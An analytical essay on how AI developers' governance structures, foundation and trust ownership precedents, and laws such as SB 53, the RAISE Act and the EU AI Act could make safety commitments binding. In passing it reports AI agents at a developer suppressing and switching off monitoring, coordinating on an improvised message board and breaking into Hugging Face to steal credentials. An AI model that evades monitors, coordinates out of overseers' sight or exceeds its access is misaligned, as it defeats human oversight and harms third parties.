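Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that a developer will endure penalties for its principles. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, arguing in a public statement that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Anthropic challenged the sanctions in court.

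The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue by the third quarter of 2026. The larger threat was that other companies doing business with the military might have to drop Claude. Anthropic's leaders could not have known in February that revenue would keep growing so quickly, so the refusal looked more expensive then than it turned out to be.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that design matters because Anthropic exists mainly to pursue a social mission under the supervision of a trust, whereas it describes OpenAI as a business that earns money for a charity to spend. Anthropic's legal form probably helped it refuse the Pentagon, since directors of a public benefit corporation can defend such a refusal more easily and investors had little power to punish it. But Amodei made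 the decision publicly as chief executive, and the trust did not yet have its majority on the board. A founder with the same convictions and firm control of an ordinary corporation could also have refused.

The refusal also did little to change what the Pentagon could get. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth moved against Anthropic, though Altman said it included similar limits. Unless those limits hold, Anthropic lost the work without changing what the Pentagon can do; if they do hold, OpenAI's contract preserves the kind of restrictions Anthropic wanted.

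The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies' production, but did not do so at the time. If it had, Anthropic's directors might have had to choose between the mission and the law, and a charter doesn't permit directors to break the law.

On June 12 the government used its power in the other direction. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they did not return until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic's board had no say. If the models were dangerous, the withdrawal reduced the risk whatever the trustees thought. But officials who can force a company to withdraw a model it considers safe may also press it to supply one it considers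 unsafe, and the Trump administration did both to Anthropic in 2026.

A governance structure is therefore most useful for decisions on which the government has no strong view. In late 2026, those still included most decisions about training runs and internal tests, because officials focused on which models reached customers and foreign countries.

### When does one developer's pause help?

Kaplan's argument against stopping alone is sometimes right, and a simple calculation shows when. Suppose two developers are racing to build a model powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and only the first to build it affects the risk. The careful developer has a 60% chance of finishing first. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if it does and 20% if its careless rival does, so the total risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%.

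Now suppose the careful developer pauses and uses the time well, which cuts the risk from its own model to 6%. The pause also makes the developer less likely to finish first. All figures are invented for illustration.

| What happens | Chance that the careful developer is first | Risk if it is first | Risk if the rival is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 60% | 10% | 20% | 14.0% |
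| Short pause | 55% | 6% | 20% | 12.3% |
| Short pause, and the rival improves its own safeguards | 55% | 6% | 16% | 10.5% |
| Long pause | 30% | 6% | 20% | 15.8% |

The short pause lowers the total risk, but the long one raises it. With these numbers, a pause helps as long as the careful developer keeps at least a 43% chance of finishing first. More generally, suppose that chance is *p* without a pause and *q* with one. The careful developer's risk is *a* without a pause and *c* after one, and the rival's risk is *b*. The pause then helps when *q*(*b* − *c*) is greater than *p*(*b* − *a*). If the rival is no more dangerous than the careful developer was before the pause, the right-hand side is zero or less, and any pause that makes the careful developer's model safer than its rival's will help.

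So whether a developer should pause depends heavily on whether it is really more careful than its competitors. Every developer has a reason to think it is, and if most of them are wrong, they will pause too rarely. OpenAI and Anthropic both suffered intrusions by their own models in 2026, which should make each less confident that handing the lead to the other would be a disaster.

The length of the lead also matters. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in a November essay that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Leads may also become more valuable. If AI doubles the speed of research, a developer six weeks ahead makes as much progress in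 that time as it used to make in twelve weeks.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. Anthropic then struggled against OpenAI during the third quarter, but in thezvi's assessment it clearly had the best model again after releasing Opus 5.5 in September. This single recovery doesn't prove that leads are easy to win back, but it is some evidence that a company can pause for a few months without permanently losing its ability to compete.

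The calculation leaves out dangers that don't depend on who is first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and stopping that test would have prevented the intrusion whatever Google or Anthropic was doing. For such accidents, a developer that pauses removes its own share of the risk, and rivals can undo the benefit only by taking more risks than they otherwise would. The condition in Anthropic's revised policy therefore looks too narrow, because a model could also escape from a developer in third place, which has less of a lead to lose by pausing.

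Pausing to protect a model from theft differs from an ordinary delay, because if a careless rival could steal the model soon after training, finishing early would be more likely than waiting to give that rival the lead. Anthropic said its six-week delay had two purposes, security and better alignment.

The third row of the table has the lowest risk because the rival also changes its behavior. Amodei relies heavily on this effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In the November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and claims that those companies then usually became more interested in the practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, which also encourages others to race towards more dangerous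 AI. Both effects are probably real. OpenAI quickly copied the promise to admit evaluators, which is an example of the first.

Rivals have less reason to match a pause they can't see. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run or will see the day it starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access to its systems that an employee has. They could confirm that the run had not begun early and report what had improved during the pause. The evaluators OpenAI has promised to admit could do the same there.

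## What do other industries show about companies locked to a purpose?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures are too new to show whether a commitment to a purpose can last, but some companies in other industries have had such a commitment for a century. Their history suggests that a purpose survives when those responsible for protecting it hold the votes, and is fragile when it depends on a contract with an owner who comes to dislike it. However, nearly all the purposes that lasted needed a healthy business, whereas a safety commitment may require a company to stop its business.

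### Danish companies owned by foundations

Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and the brewer Carlsberg are both publicly traded. In each company, a charitable foundation holds about three-quarters of the votes with less than a third of the shares.

Novo Nordisk's foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, each with ten times as many votes as an ordinary share. If a foundation owns 25 of a company's 100 shares and each of its shares has ten votes, it holds 250 of the 325 votes, or 77%. The rules of Novo Nordisk's foundation also forbid it to sell these shares, so it could still outvote a bidder who bought every share on the market.

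The founder of an industrial foundation permanently gives it their shares in a company. The foundation has no owners, its board usually chooses its own successors, and a public authority must approve any change of purpose. Denmark has more than 1,300 foundations, and about 400 of them matter economically because they own companies, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*. Together they account for about a tenth of the country's private business.

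Foundations do use their power over the companies they control. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's foundation disagreed with the company's board over how quickly to bring in new directors, after the company had lost ground to a competitor. The chair and six other directors left, and within a month the foundation's chair also chaired the company's board. OpenAI's nonprofit could not make its change of leadership last in 2023, but Novo Nordisk's foundation was trying to make the company more competitive, which investors and staff have less reason to resist.

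*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) compared the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992. The foundation-owned companies performed slightly better than those with personal owners or widely scattered stockholders. Standard economic theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly, because nobody can dismiss a foundation's board for running the business poorly.

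*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, a later study by Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, used Danish data to examine companies' time horizons. It found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, had less debt and were more likely to survive.

IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, written by a co-author of the research it describes, reports that foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings in a comparison across 28 countries. Those ratings depend heavily on policies and disclosure, so they are weak evidence of how a company would handle a single very dangerous decision.

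The definition of ownership can also be loose. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2022) describes a study, presented by Steen Thomsen in 2022, that counted a foundation as a company's owner if it was the largest owner and had at least 10% of the votes, though 10% isn't enough to block a decision alone.

The main difficulty is that founders tend to give foundations companies that are already established and profitable, which alone could explain why foundation-owned companies last. Suppose half of all new companies are sturdy, with a 1% chance of failing each year, and half are fragile, with a 10% chance. After 20 years, 82% of the sturdy companies and 12% of the fragile ones survive, or 47% overall, and 87% of the survivors are sturdy. If founders donate a random selection of these survivors to foundations, 73% of the donated companies will last another 20 years, even if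 the foundations have no effect on survival.

Researchers can remove part of this effect by comparing companies of the same age and size. They can't easily adjust for an unusually cautious founder who would have built a cautious company under any ownership structure. Some of the research is also funded by an organization with an interest in the results. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a project it funds on owners like itself. Even a favorable review of the evidence, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), warns that the model needs good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

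The Danish record is still good evidence that a foundation can keep control of a large listed company for decades without ruining it.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for its left-wing campaigns, tried to protect its purpose by contract when the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000. Co-founder Ben Cohen later filed the merger agreement in court as an exhibit to the *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022).

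The agreement gave Ben & Jerry's its own 11-member board. Seven were independent directors who chose their own successors, and Unilever picked only one member besides the chief executive. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and brand integrity. It could block new products, recipes, marketing and licenses that a majority reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity.

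| Matter | Who decided | Who could sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and removing independent directors | The independent directors | Anyone on the board just before the breach, or a rejected nominee |
| Social mission and brand integrity | Mainly the Ben & Jerry's board | Only the companies that signed the agreement |
| Hiring and firing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith | Only the companies that signed the agreement |
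| Annual business plan, if the two sides disagreed | Unilever | Only the companies that signed the agreement |
| Staff numbers, the Vermont base and a "liveable wage" | Fixed in the agreement, partly for two or five years | Two named directors acting together, with Unilever's side paying their legal fees |

Enforcement turned out to be the weak point of Unilever's agreement with Ben & Jerry's. Two directors could sue Unilever at its own expense if it violated the agreement, as Food Online (2000) reported, but that right did not cover the social mission. Only the signatories, Ben & Jerry's itself and two Unilever subsidiaries, could enforce that part. Since Unilever now owned Ben & Jerry's, it was on both sides of the contract.

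The arrangement worked for about twenty years. The independent directors say they kept a Vermont factory from closing, resisted cheaper ingredients and kept out genetically modified ones. These claims come from their side's brief in the current lawsuit, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several US state pension funds sold their Unilever shares or cut back their business with the company. Unilever then arranged to sell the local brand rights to an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, so that sales could continue, and Ben & Jerry's sued in July 2022 (Fortune, 2022).

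Investors also sued Unilever for not telling them sooner about the board's decision. The judge ruled that Unilever hadn't needed to, because it had kept operational control over whether to carry out the decision, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*. In the court's view, the board's "primary responsibility" did not give it final authority.

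Unilever and the independent directors settled their case in December 2022, and Unilever promised to respect the board's authority. The directors sued again in November 2024. They allege that Unilever blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and, later, posts criticizing Donald Trump. They also allege that it forced out the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with them. Unilever says it acted within its contractual rights, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

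In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days, Magnum introduced new rules on who could serve on the Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year term limit that counted past service. Ben & Jerry's merger agreement allowed the owner to remove independent directors only if most of them asked for it. Magnum says it didn't remove anyone, because the directors had become "ineligible" (ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026)).

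The term limit removed three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight board members had left by late January 2026, and that both remaining members had links to Magnum or Unilever. The directors' brief quotes an earlier assurance from Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

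Magnum alleges that Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). Mittal has sued Unilever for defamation over earlier allegations of financial misconduct (Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026)). If Magnum is right, it had a reason unrelated to the mission for wanting a new chair. But the contract left that decision to the independent directors, and the term limit also removed two of Mittal's colleagues.

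On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever and part of an eighth (Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026)). Castel held that the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors had argued that their powers could then be enforced only if Unilever, or a chief executive it had appointed, decided to sue Unilever. According to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026), Castel accepted that the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting its right to sue, but enforced the limits.

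The court ruled that these plaintiffs couldn't enforce Unilever's promises about the mission. It did not decide whether Unilever had broken them. The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, which fits the one part of the agreement on board governance that individual directors can enforce. Claims over payments under the 2022 settlement also continue. Cohen is campaigning to "Free Ben & Jerry's" (Fortune's *They ain't got no soul* (2026)). The founders were still trying to separate the brand from Magnum when Magnum published its third-quarter results (RetailDetail's *L'été prolongé fait sonner la caisse chez Magnum*).

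The case bears out what Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk" up to 2021, and the opposite risk afterwards. The independent directors imposed real costs on Unilever. But the company's owner controlled the money, the chief executive and the bylaws, and once it lost patience with the directors, it needed only a few days to change the board.

OpenAI's nonprofit is better placed than the Ben & Jerry's board was because it sits above the company. A closer parallel is a safety board inside a large corporation, which is roughly what DeepMind wanted from Google. Anthropic's trust has more power than the Ben & Jerry's board did, but there too only parties with a financial interest can go to court over the mission.

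### A certificate and a newspaper

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had much weaker protection for its purpose. B Lab certified its social and environmental standards in 2012, and Etsy kept the certification when it went public in 2015. To keep it longer, Etsy would have had to become a public benefit corporation, which was harder before Delaware eased the rules in 2020.

By early 2017 Etsy's shares were trading well below their listing price. A hedge fund with about 2% of the shares publicly demanded lower costs and asked the board to consider selling the company. In May the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and Etsy then cut more than a fifth of its staff. That November Etsy announced it would give up the certificate rather than change its legal form.

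The hedge fund publicly complained about Etsy's spending, not the certificate. Etsy's commitment depended on managers who believed in it, and it didn't last long after the board replaced them. Ending it required no stockholder vote or court approval. The safeguards promise that Anthropic dropped in 2026 had a similar status.

A trust that owns all of a company's shares can help protect the company's purpose, as the history of the *Guardian* newspaper shows. In 1936 the paper's owner, John Scott, gave the shares to a trust, partly because inheritance tax might have forced the family to sell. The Scott Trust's purpose is to secure the paper's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity. In 1966, when the paper was losing money, the company's chairman wanted to merge it with *The Times*. The trust's chairman and the editor resisted, and the merger never happened.

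The trust had no outside investors to satisfy and had other income, advantages that AI developers lack. For years the profitable *Manchester Evening News* supported the *Guardian*. The trust's endowment, built largely by selling a car-advertising business, is now more than £1 billion, enough to cover roughly a week of Anthropic's payments for cloud computing.

Even so, the trust protected only what its stated purpose covered. In December 2024 it approved the sale of the *Observer*, the *Guardian*'s Sunday sister paper, although journalists at both papers had gone on strike against the deal.

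### How much of this applies to AI?

According to Sasin, foundations that own companies typically aim to keep the company alive, give money to charity and support the founder's family, all of which require profits. Such a foundation may be more patient than other investors, but it will seldom disagree with them about whether to sell the product at all. The Scott Trust likewise wanted the *Guardian* to keep publishing. By contrast, a body responsible for AI safety might have to shelve a finished model, and the OpenAI Foundation would lose some of its own wealth by doing so.

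The West Bank decision is the closest of these cases to a safety halt, because the guardians told a profitable business to stop some of its sales. The owner found a way around them within a year. A halt at an AI developer would cost far more than losing one ice cream market, although the guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic also have stronger powers. The Danish foundations are good evidence for one of the five conditions, that a governing body's authority can last for decades. They provide much less evidence about whether it would be willing to act.

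Low debt may be the most useful feature of foundation-owned companies for AI safety. A company that owes little can pause work without going bankrupt. Anthropic has instead taken on long-term obligations through its cloud contracts.

If the most dangerous period for AI is the next few years, a structure doesn't have to last a century, and the one at Ben & Jerry's worked for about twenty years before it broke down. But AI developers face far more intense pressure, and the courts are slow. Judge Castel took 21 months from the start of the second lawsuit to rule on who could bring most of the claims. Developers can train and release several models in that time, so a ruling that a board should have been able to stop one of them would come too late.

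The comparison with AI also depends on who gets hurt. If Ben & Jerry's abandons its mission, customers can notice and buy another brand, and a later owner can restore what was lost. People harmed by an AI system that escapes control may never have been customers, have no vote at the company and may not be able to undo the damage. Older industries can also put outsiders at risk, but the owner is rarely the last safeguard. For example, medicines regulators, not Novo Nordisk's foundation, decide whether a new drug is safe enough to sell. So in a century of foundation ownership, there have been very few tests of whether an owner will protect outsiders from its own company's product.

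## What would make such a structure bind, and how does it compare with regulation?

A medicines regulator can refuse to approve a new drug, whatever the company's owners want. The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union don't require a regulator to approve AI models in this way, so a lot depends on people inside the company. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to strengthen their position, mostly by helping a governing body learn of danger or keep its authority. Binding the company's rivals as well requires a law, but California's and New York's laws mainly hold developers to safety promises they write themselves, and the maximum fine for a first violation is less than Anthropic's revenue in ten minutes.

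### Making a board's authority harder to remove

The easiest improvement is to publish the agreements that a structure depends on, which Anthropic avoided doing for years. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to release the contract behind the SSC's approval right and the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. It also calls on OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights and the Foundation's power over the board would survive a stock market listing.

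Publishing the terms of a body's authority helps that authority last, because outsiders can't object to a change in terms they have never seen. It may also make employees more willing to obey, since those who know that a committee has the power to refuse a training run are less likely to treat a refusal as a power grab. The main drawback is that opponents can search the documents for loopholes. Publication also doesn't remove the need for preparation. OpenAI's staff revolted in 2023 even though the nonprofit's control of the company was public knowledge.

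A stronger measure would forbid any weakening of the structure without the consent of an independent body. Denmark requires such consent when a foundation wants to change its purpose. California's attorney general only gets notice of certain changes at OpenAI and must go to court to stop them. Under a consent rule, those changes could not take effect unless the attorney general agreed, so the existing safeguards would stay in place during any delay. At Anthropic, such a rule would prevent the founders and employees from overruling the trust by themselves.

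It is hard to find an enforcer who is independent enough. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An official whose state benefits this much has some stake in the companies' success, although Attorney General Bonta still sued OpenAI.

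### How tight should the lock be?

Making a company's governance structure impossible to change preserves its mistakes as well as its mission. Suppose that people propose ten changes over ten years, of which six would correct real mistakes and four would weaken the structure's safety powers. If all ten pass, the company gets every correction and every weakening. If the founders have made change impossible, it gets none of them. If an independent body must approve each change, it might accept five of the six corrections and mistakenly let through one of the four weakenings.

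With these invented numbers, the independent body does better than the permanent lock unless one weakening amendment does more than five times as much harm as one correction does good. Few amendments at an ordinary company would reach that ratio. At an AI developer, one might, because removing the power to halt a dangerous model could contribute to an irreversible disaster. But a permanent lock could also cause such a disaster. If lawyers had permanently limited a committee's veto to public releases, the committee could never gain power over the internal models that caused the trouble in 2026.

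The other danger is bad trustees. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and if they grew complacent, a permanent lock would also protect their power to choose complacent directors. Trustees who were too quick to halt development could also do harm by letting a careless rival take the lead.

It would help to make the trust's powers harder to remove than its trustees. The founding documents could firmly protect the trust's majority on the board, but set fixed terms for trustees, reserve a place for a specialist in AI risk and let a court dismiss any trustee who neglects the role. The company must not be able to change those rules alone, or it could use them as Magnum used its term limit at Ben & Jerry's.

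Founders could also delay amendments instead of forbidding them. If a change took effect only six months after the company published it, employees and officials would have time to object, and an uncontroversial correction would still go through. The delay would be harmful if the existing rules turned out to be dangerous, so it should apply only to changes that reduce a safety body's powers.

### Getting bad news to the people who can act

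Fan and Nguyen propose amending state corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. They would review the company's rules for managing risk, recommend them to the full board and require periodic audits. The idea comes from the audit committees of listed companies, which oversee the accounts and run a channel for staff complaints about accounting.

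The committee would mainly help the board learn of danger. Its expertise might also make the board more willing to act, but a committee that only makes recommendations can't halt anything by itself. OpenAI's SSC has more power, but neither it nor the safety committee on Anthropic's board would qualify on expertise, because both include people from other fields.

Fan and Nguyen concede that the rule would cost start-ups money they need for building models. Qualified people may be even harder to find than the money, since many experts in AI safety have worked for a developer or own shares in one. As written, the proposal would also not cover Google and Meta, which are no longer start-ups. And because it relies on state corporate law, a company could avoid it by incorporating in a state that had not adopted it.

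A committee still depends on what managers tell it. Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, has argued that developers also need an internal audit function, a team of employees that checks whether the company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of to senior managers. For example, the auditors check whether the safety team ran its required tests and whether anyone followed up on alarming results, but they don't decide whether a model is safe.

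An auditor with a checklist could have found that OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. An auditor would therefore have to test the monitors as well as confirm that they were on. Schuett acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on the auditors' ability to spot bad practice.

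A developer could instead seek judgment from an outside ethics board. Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier have set out the main choices in designing one: its responsibilities, legal structure, members and resources, how it makes decisions, and whether those decisions bind the company. Legal structure matters because a company can easily dissolve a purely advisory body. Google dissolved its outside AI council in 2019, about a week after announcing it, when employees and others objected to some of the members. Meta's Oversight Board has a stronger structure, with its own trust for funding and the power to make binding decisions about individual posts.

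An ethics board with binding powers and no stake in the company could be more willing to act than directors, and its powers would be harder to remove. But it would hear of problems later than insiders, and sharing details of unreleased models with more people increases the risk of leaks. An internal body with a veto seems more useful in an emergency during a training run, while an outside board is better suited to slower questions, such as whether to give agents control of a company's own security systems.

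Staff need a way to reach directors when managers ignore or misunderstand a warning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already requires large developers to provide one. They must let employees who manage the risk of serious incidents report dangers anonymously, and must give those who do so monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers must receive the reports at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them personally.

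A quarter is too long to wait for a report. OpenAI's agents began using their improvised message board on May 12, 2026, and were stealing Hugging Face's credentials 60 days later, so a report made in May could lawfully have reached the directors after the attack. The law also doesn't name the bodies that hold the special powers. The SSC's chair can see whatever the company's board receives, but Anthropic's trustees would have to ask for it.

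A developer could fix both problems by sending serious reports straight to the SSC or the trustees within a day or two. The recipient would need staff to separate real warnings from misunderstandings and personal grievances. A part-time committee that received too many false alarms might stop reading the reports carefully.

### Giving up extreme profits in advance

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, in which a developer promises to give away a share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The main purpose is to spread the gains from AI, but the clause could also make directors and investors more willing to accept caution.

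Suppose the clause takes half of any annual profit above $1.2 trillion, about 1% of the world's output. A cautious plan is certain to earn $1.2 trillion, while a hasty plan has a 55% chance of earning $3 trillion and otherwise earns nothing. Without the clause, the hasty plan earns $1.65 trillion on average. With it, the company would keep only $2.1 trillion if the hasty plan succeeded, so that plan would earn it about $1.16 trillion on average, slightly less than the cautious plan.

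No company has ever made profits on that scale, so the promise costs little today. For the same reason, it has almost no effect on a company racing to earn its first $100 billion. If all the leading developers signed, the clause would also make winning less valuable to each of them, which could slightly reduce the incentive to race. Like any safety rule, the clause needs a mechanism that stops the company from dropping it later, as OpenAI's removal of its profit cap shows.

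### What the three laws require

The two state laws cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Europe's duties start at a lower threshold, generally 10^25 operations.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties began in August 2025; the European Commission gained its powers to enforce them in August 2026 |
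| Safety framework | Publish one and follow it | Publish a detailed one and follow it | Assess and reduce severe risks; the code of practice asks for a written framework |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Staff who report dangers | Ban on retaliation; anonymous channel | No provision in the act | General EU whistleblower law applies |
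| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws shorten the reporting time to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines.

On annual revenue of $67 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate in mid-2026, the maximum European penalty would be about $2 billion, while California's $1 million would equal about eight minutes of revenue.

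According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers cut the maximum fine in California's original proposal from $10 million, removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. New York also cut its fines, from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

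California's narrower definition of an incident could exclude near misses involving loss of control. Developers must report loss of control of a model if it kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behavior. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the intrusion. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state alleges OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, and OpenAI could make the same argument about that incident. Yet regulators could learn the most from near misses like these before somebody gets hurt.

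The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition but also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write rules, including further reporting requirements. Large developers must pay for the office and file a statement with it before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

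The European Union's AI Act is stronger on paper because it requires developers to reduce severe risks, regardless of their own policies. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order safeguards and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. Under the law's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, developers are also supposed to give a board committee or another independent body responsibility for overseeing severe risks, and to have something like an internal audit team check the process. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could invoke that exemption for an internal model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

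The United States has no comparable federal law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require safety plans, incident reports and reviews by independent verification organizations (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). Its original text would have stopped states from adding their own obligations in these areas. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

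*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes as of December 1. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes a law more likely, though the president could veto it. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws with an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

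### A developer that ignores its own framework

Suppose a developer has promised in its published framework to stop training any model that reaches a critical level of hacking ability until outside testers approve the safeguards. In February 2027 a model reaches that level. The chief executive keeps training it for another month because a rival is about to release a better one.

| Source of authority | Who can act | What they can do | Main weakness |
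|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PBC charter | Directors; stockholders with a large enough stake | Order a stop; sue over how directors balanced interests | Courts defer to an informed board |
| OpenAI's structure | The SSC, the Foundation, two attorneys general | Refuse approval, replace directors, go to court | The contract that may cover training is secret |
| Anthropic's structure | The board; the trustees | Order a stop; replace directors | Replacing directors could take longer than the training |
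| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Seek a fine | The fine is small and comes afterwards |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | Seek a fine | The same, though fines rise for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Order safeguards, restrict the model, impose a large fine | The research exemption may apply until release |

Under the charter, the directors can stop the training the same day, which no attorney general could do, but only if someone tells them in time. If they are told and do nothing, the trustees or the Foundation can replace them, but probably not before the end of the month.

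Under SB 53, the employee who notices the violation can report it to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. The attorney general can then sue. The law doesn't specify whether 28 days of forbidden training is one violation or many. Even if a court counted each day separately, the maximum fine would be $28 million, which is less than Anthropic's revenue over four hours. SB 53 provides only for a fine here, so a court order to stop the training would need another legal basis, such as the unfair competition and nuisance claims that Bonta brought against OpenAI.

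State law has one larger effect, because Delaware directors may not knowingly let their company break the law. SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its safety framework, which could previously pass as a business judgment. Directors who knew about the February violation and allowed it would therefore risk a claim of bad faith. Stockholders could probably bring that claim without the minimum stake they need to enforce a PBC's balancing duty. No court has tested this combination of SB 53 and Delaware law, but it would give a worried director a strong argument that the board's only lawful choice is to stop.

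The weak point of SB 53 is that developers write the promises it enforces. According to Not For Private Gain, the policy OpenAI wrote to comply with the law says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, whereas its older Preparedness Framework commits it to work with them on evaluations. The newer policy also omits the promise to stop development at critical levels of capability. A company with a similar pair of policies could keep training a model that had reached a critical level without breaking the policy backed by fines. It might still break the law if it publicly claimed to follow the stricter policy, since SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

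### Do voluntary structures delay regulation?

A charter that mentions humanity and a board with distinguished trustees may persuade lawmakers that a company can supervise itself. If the structure then fails, the public loses time as well as protection. The history of the state laws partly supports this objection. Both legislatures noted in the laws that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, then made that practice compulsory without requiring much more. Lawmakers may have limited their demands to what companies were already willing to do.

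But lobbying, the industry's importance to state budgets and the threat of federal intervention could explain the same result. There is little sign that the unusual legal forms themselves led to any leniency. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply based on computing power and revenue, and neither exempts a company for having a nonprofit parent or a public benefit charter. Bonta sued OpenAI about a year after negotiating its restructuring, and alleged that its assurances about safety were deceptive. Voluntary commitments can therefore help regulators, although companies that see this may promise less.

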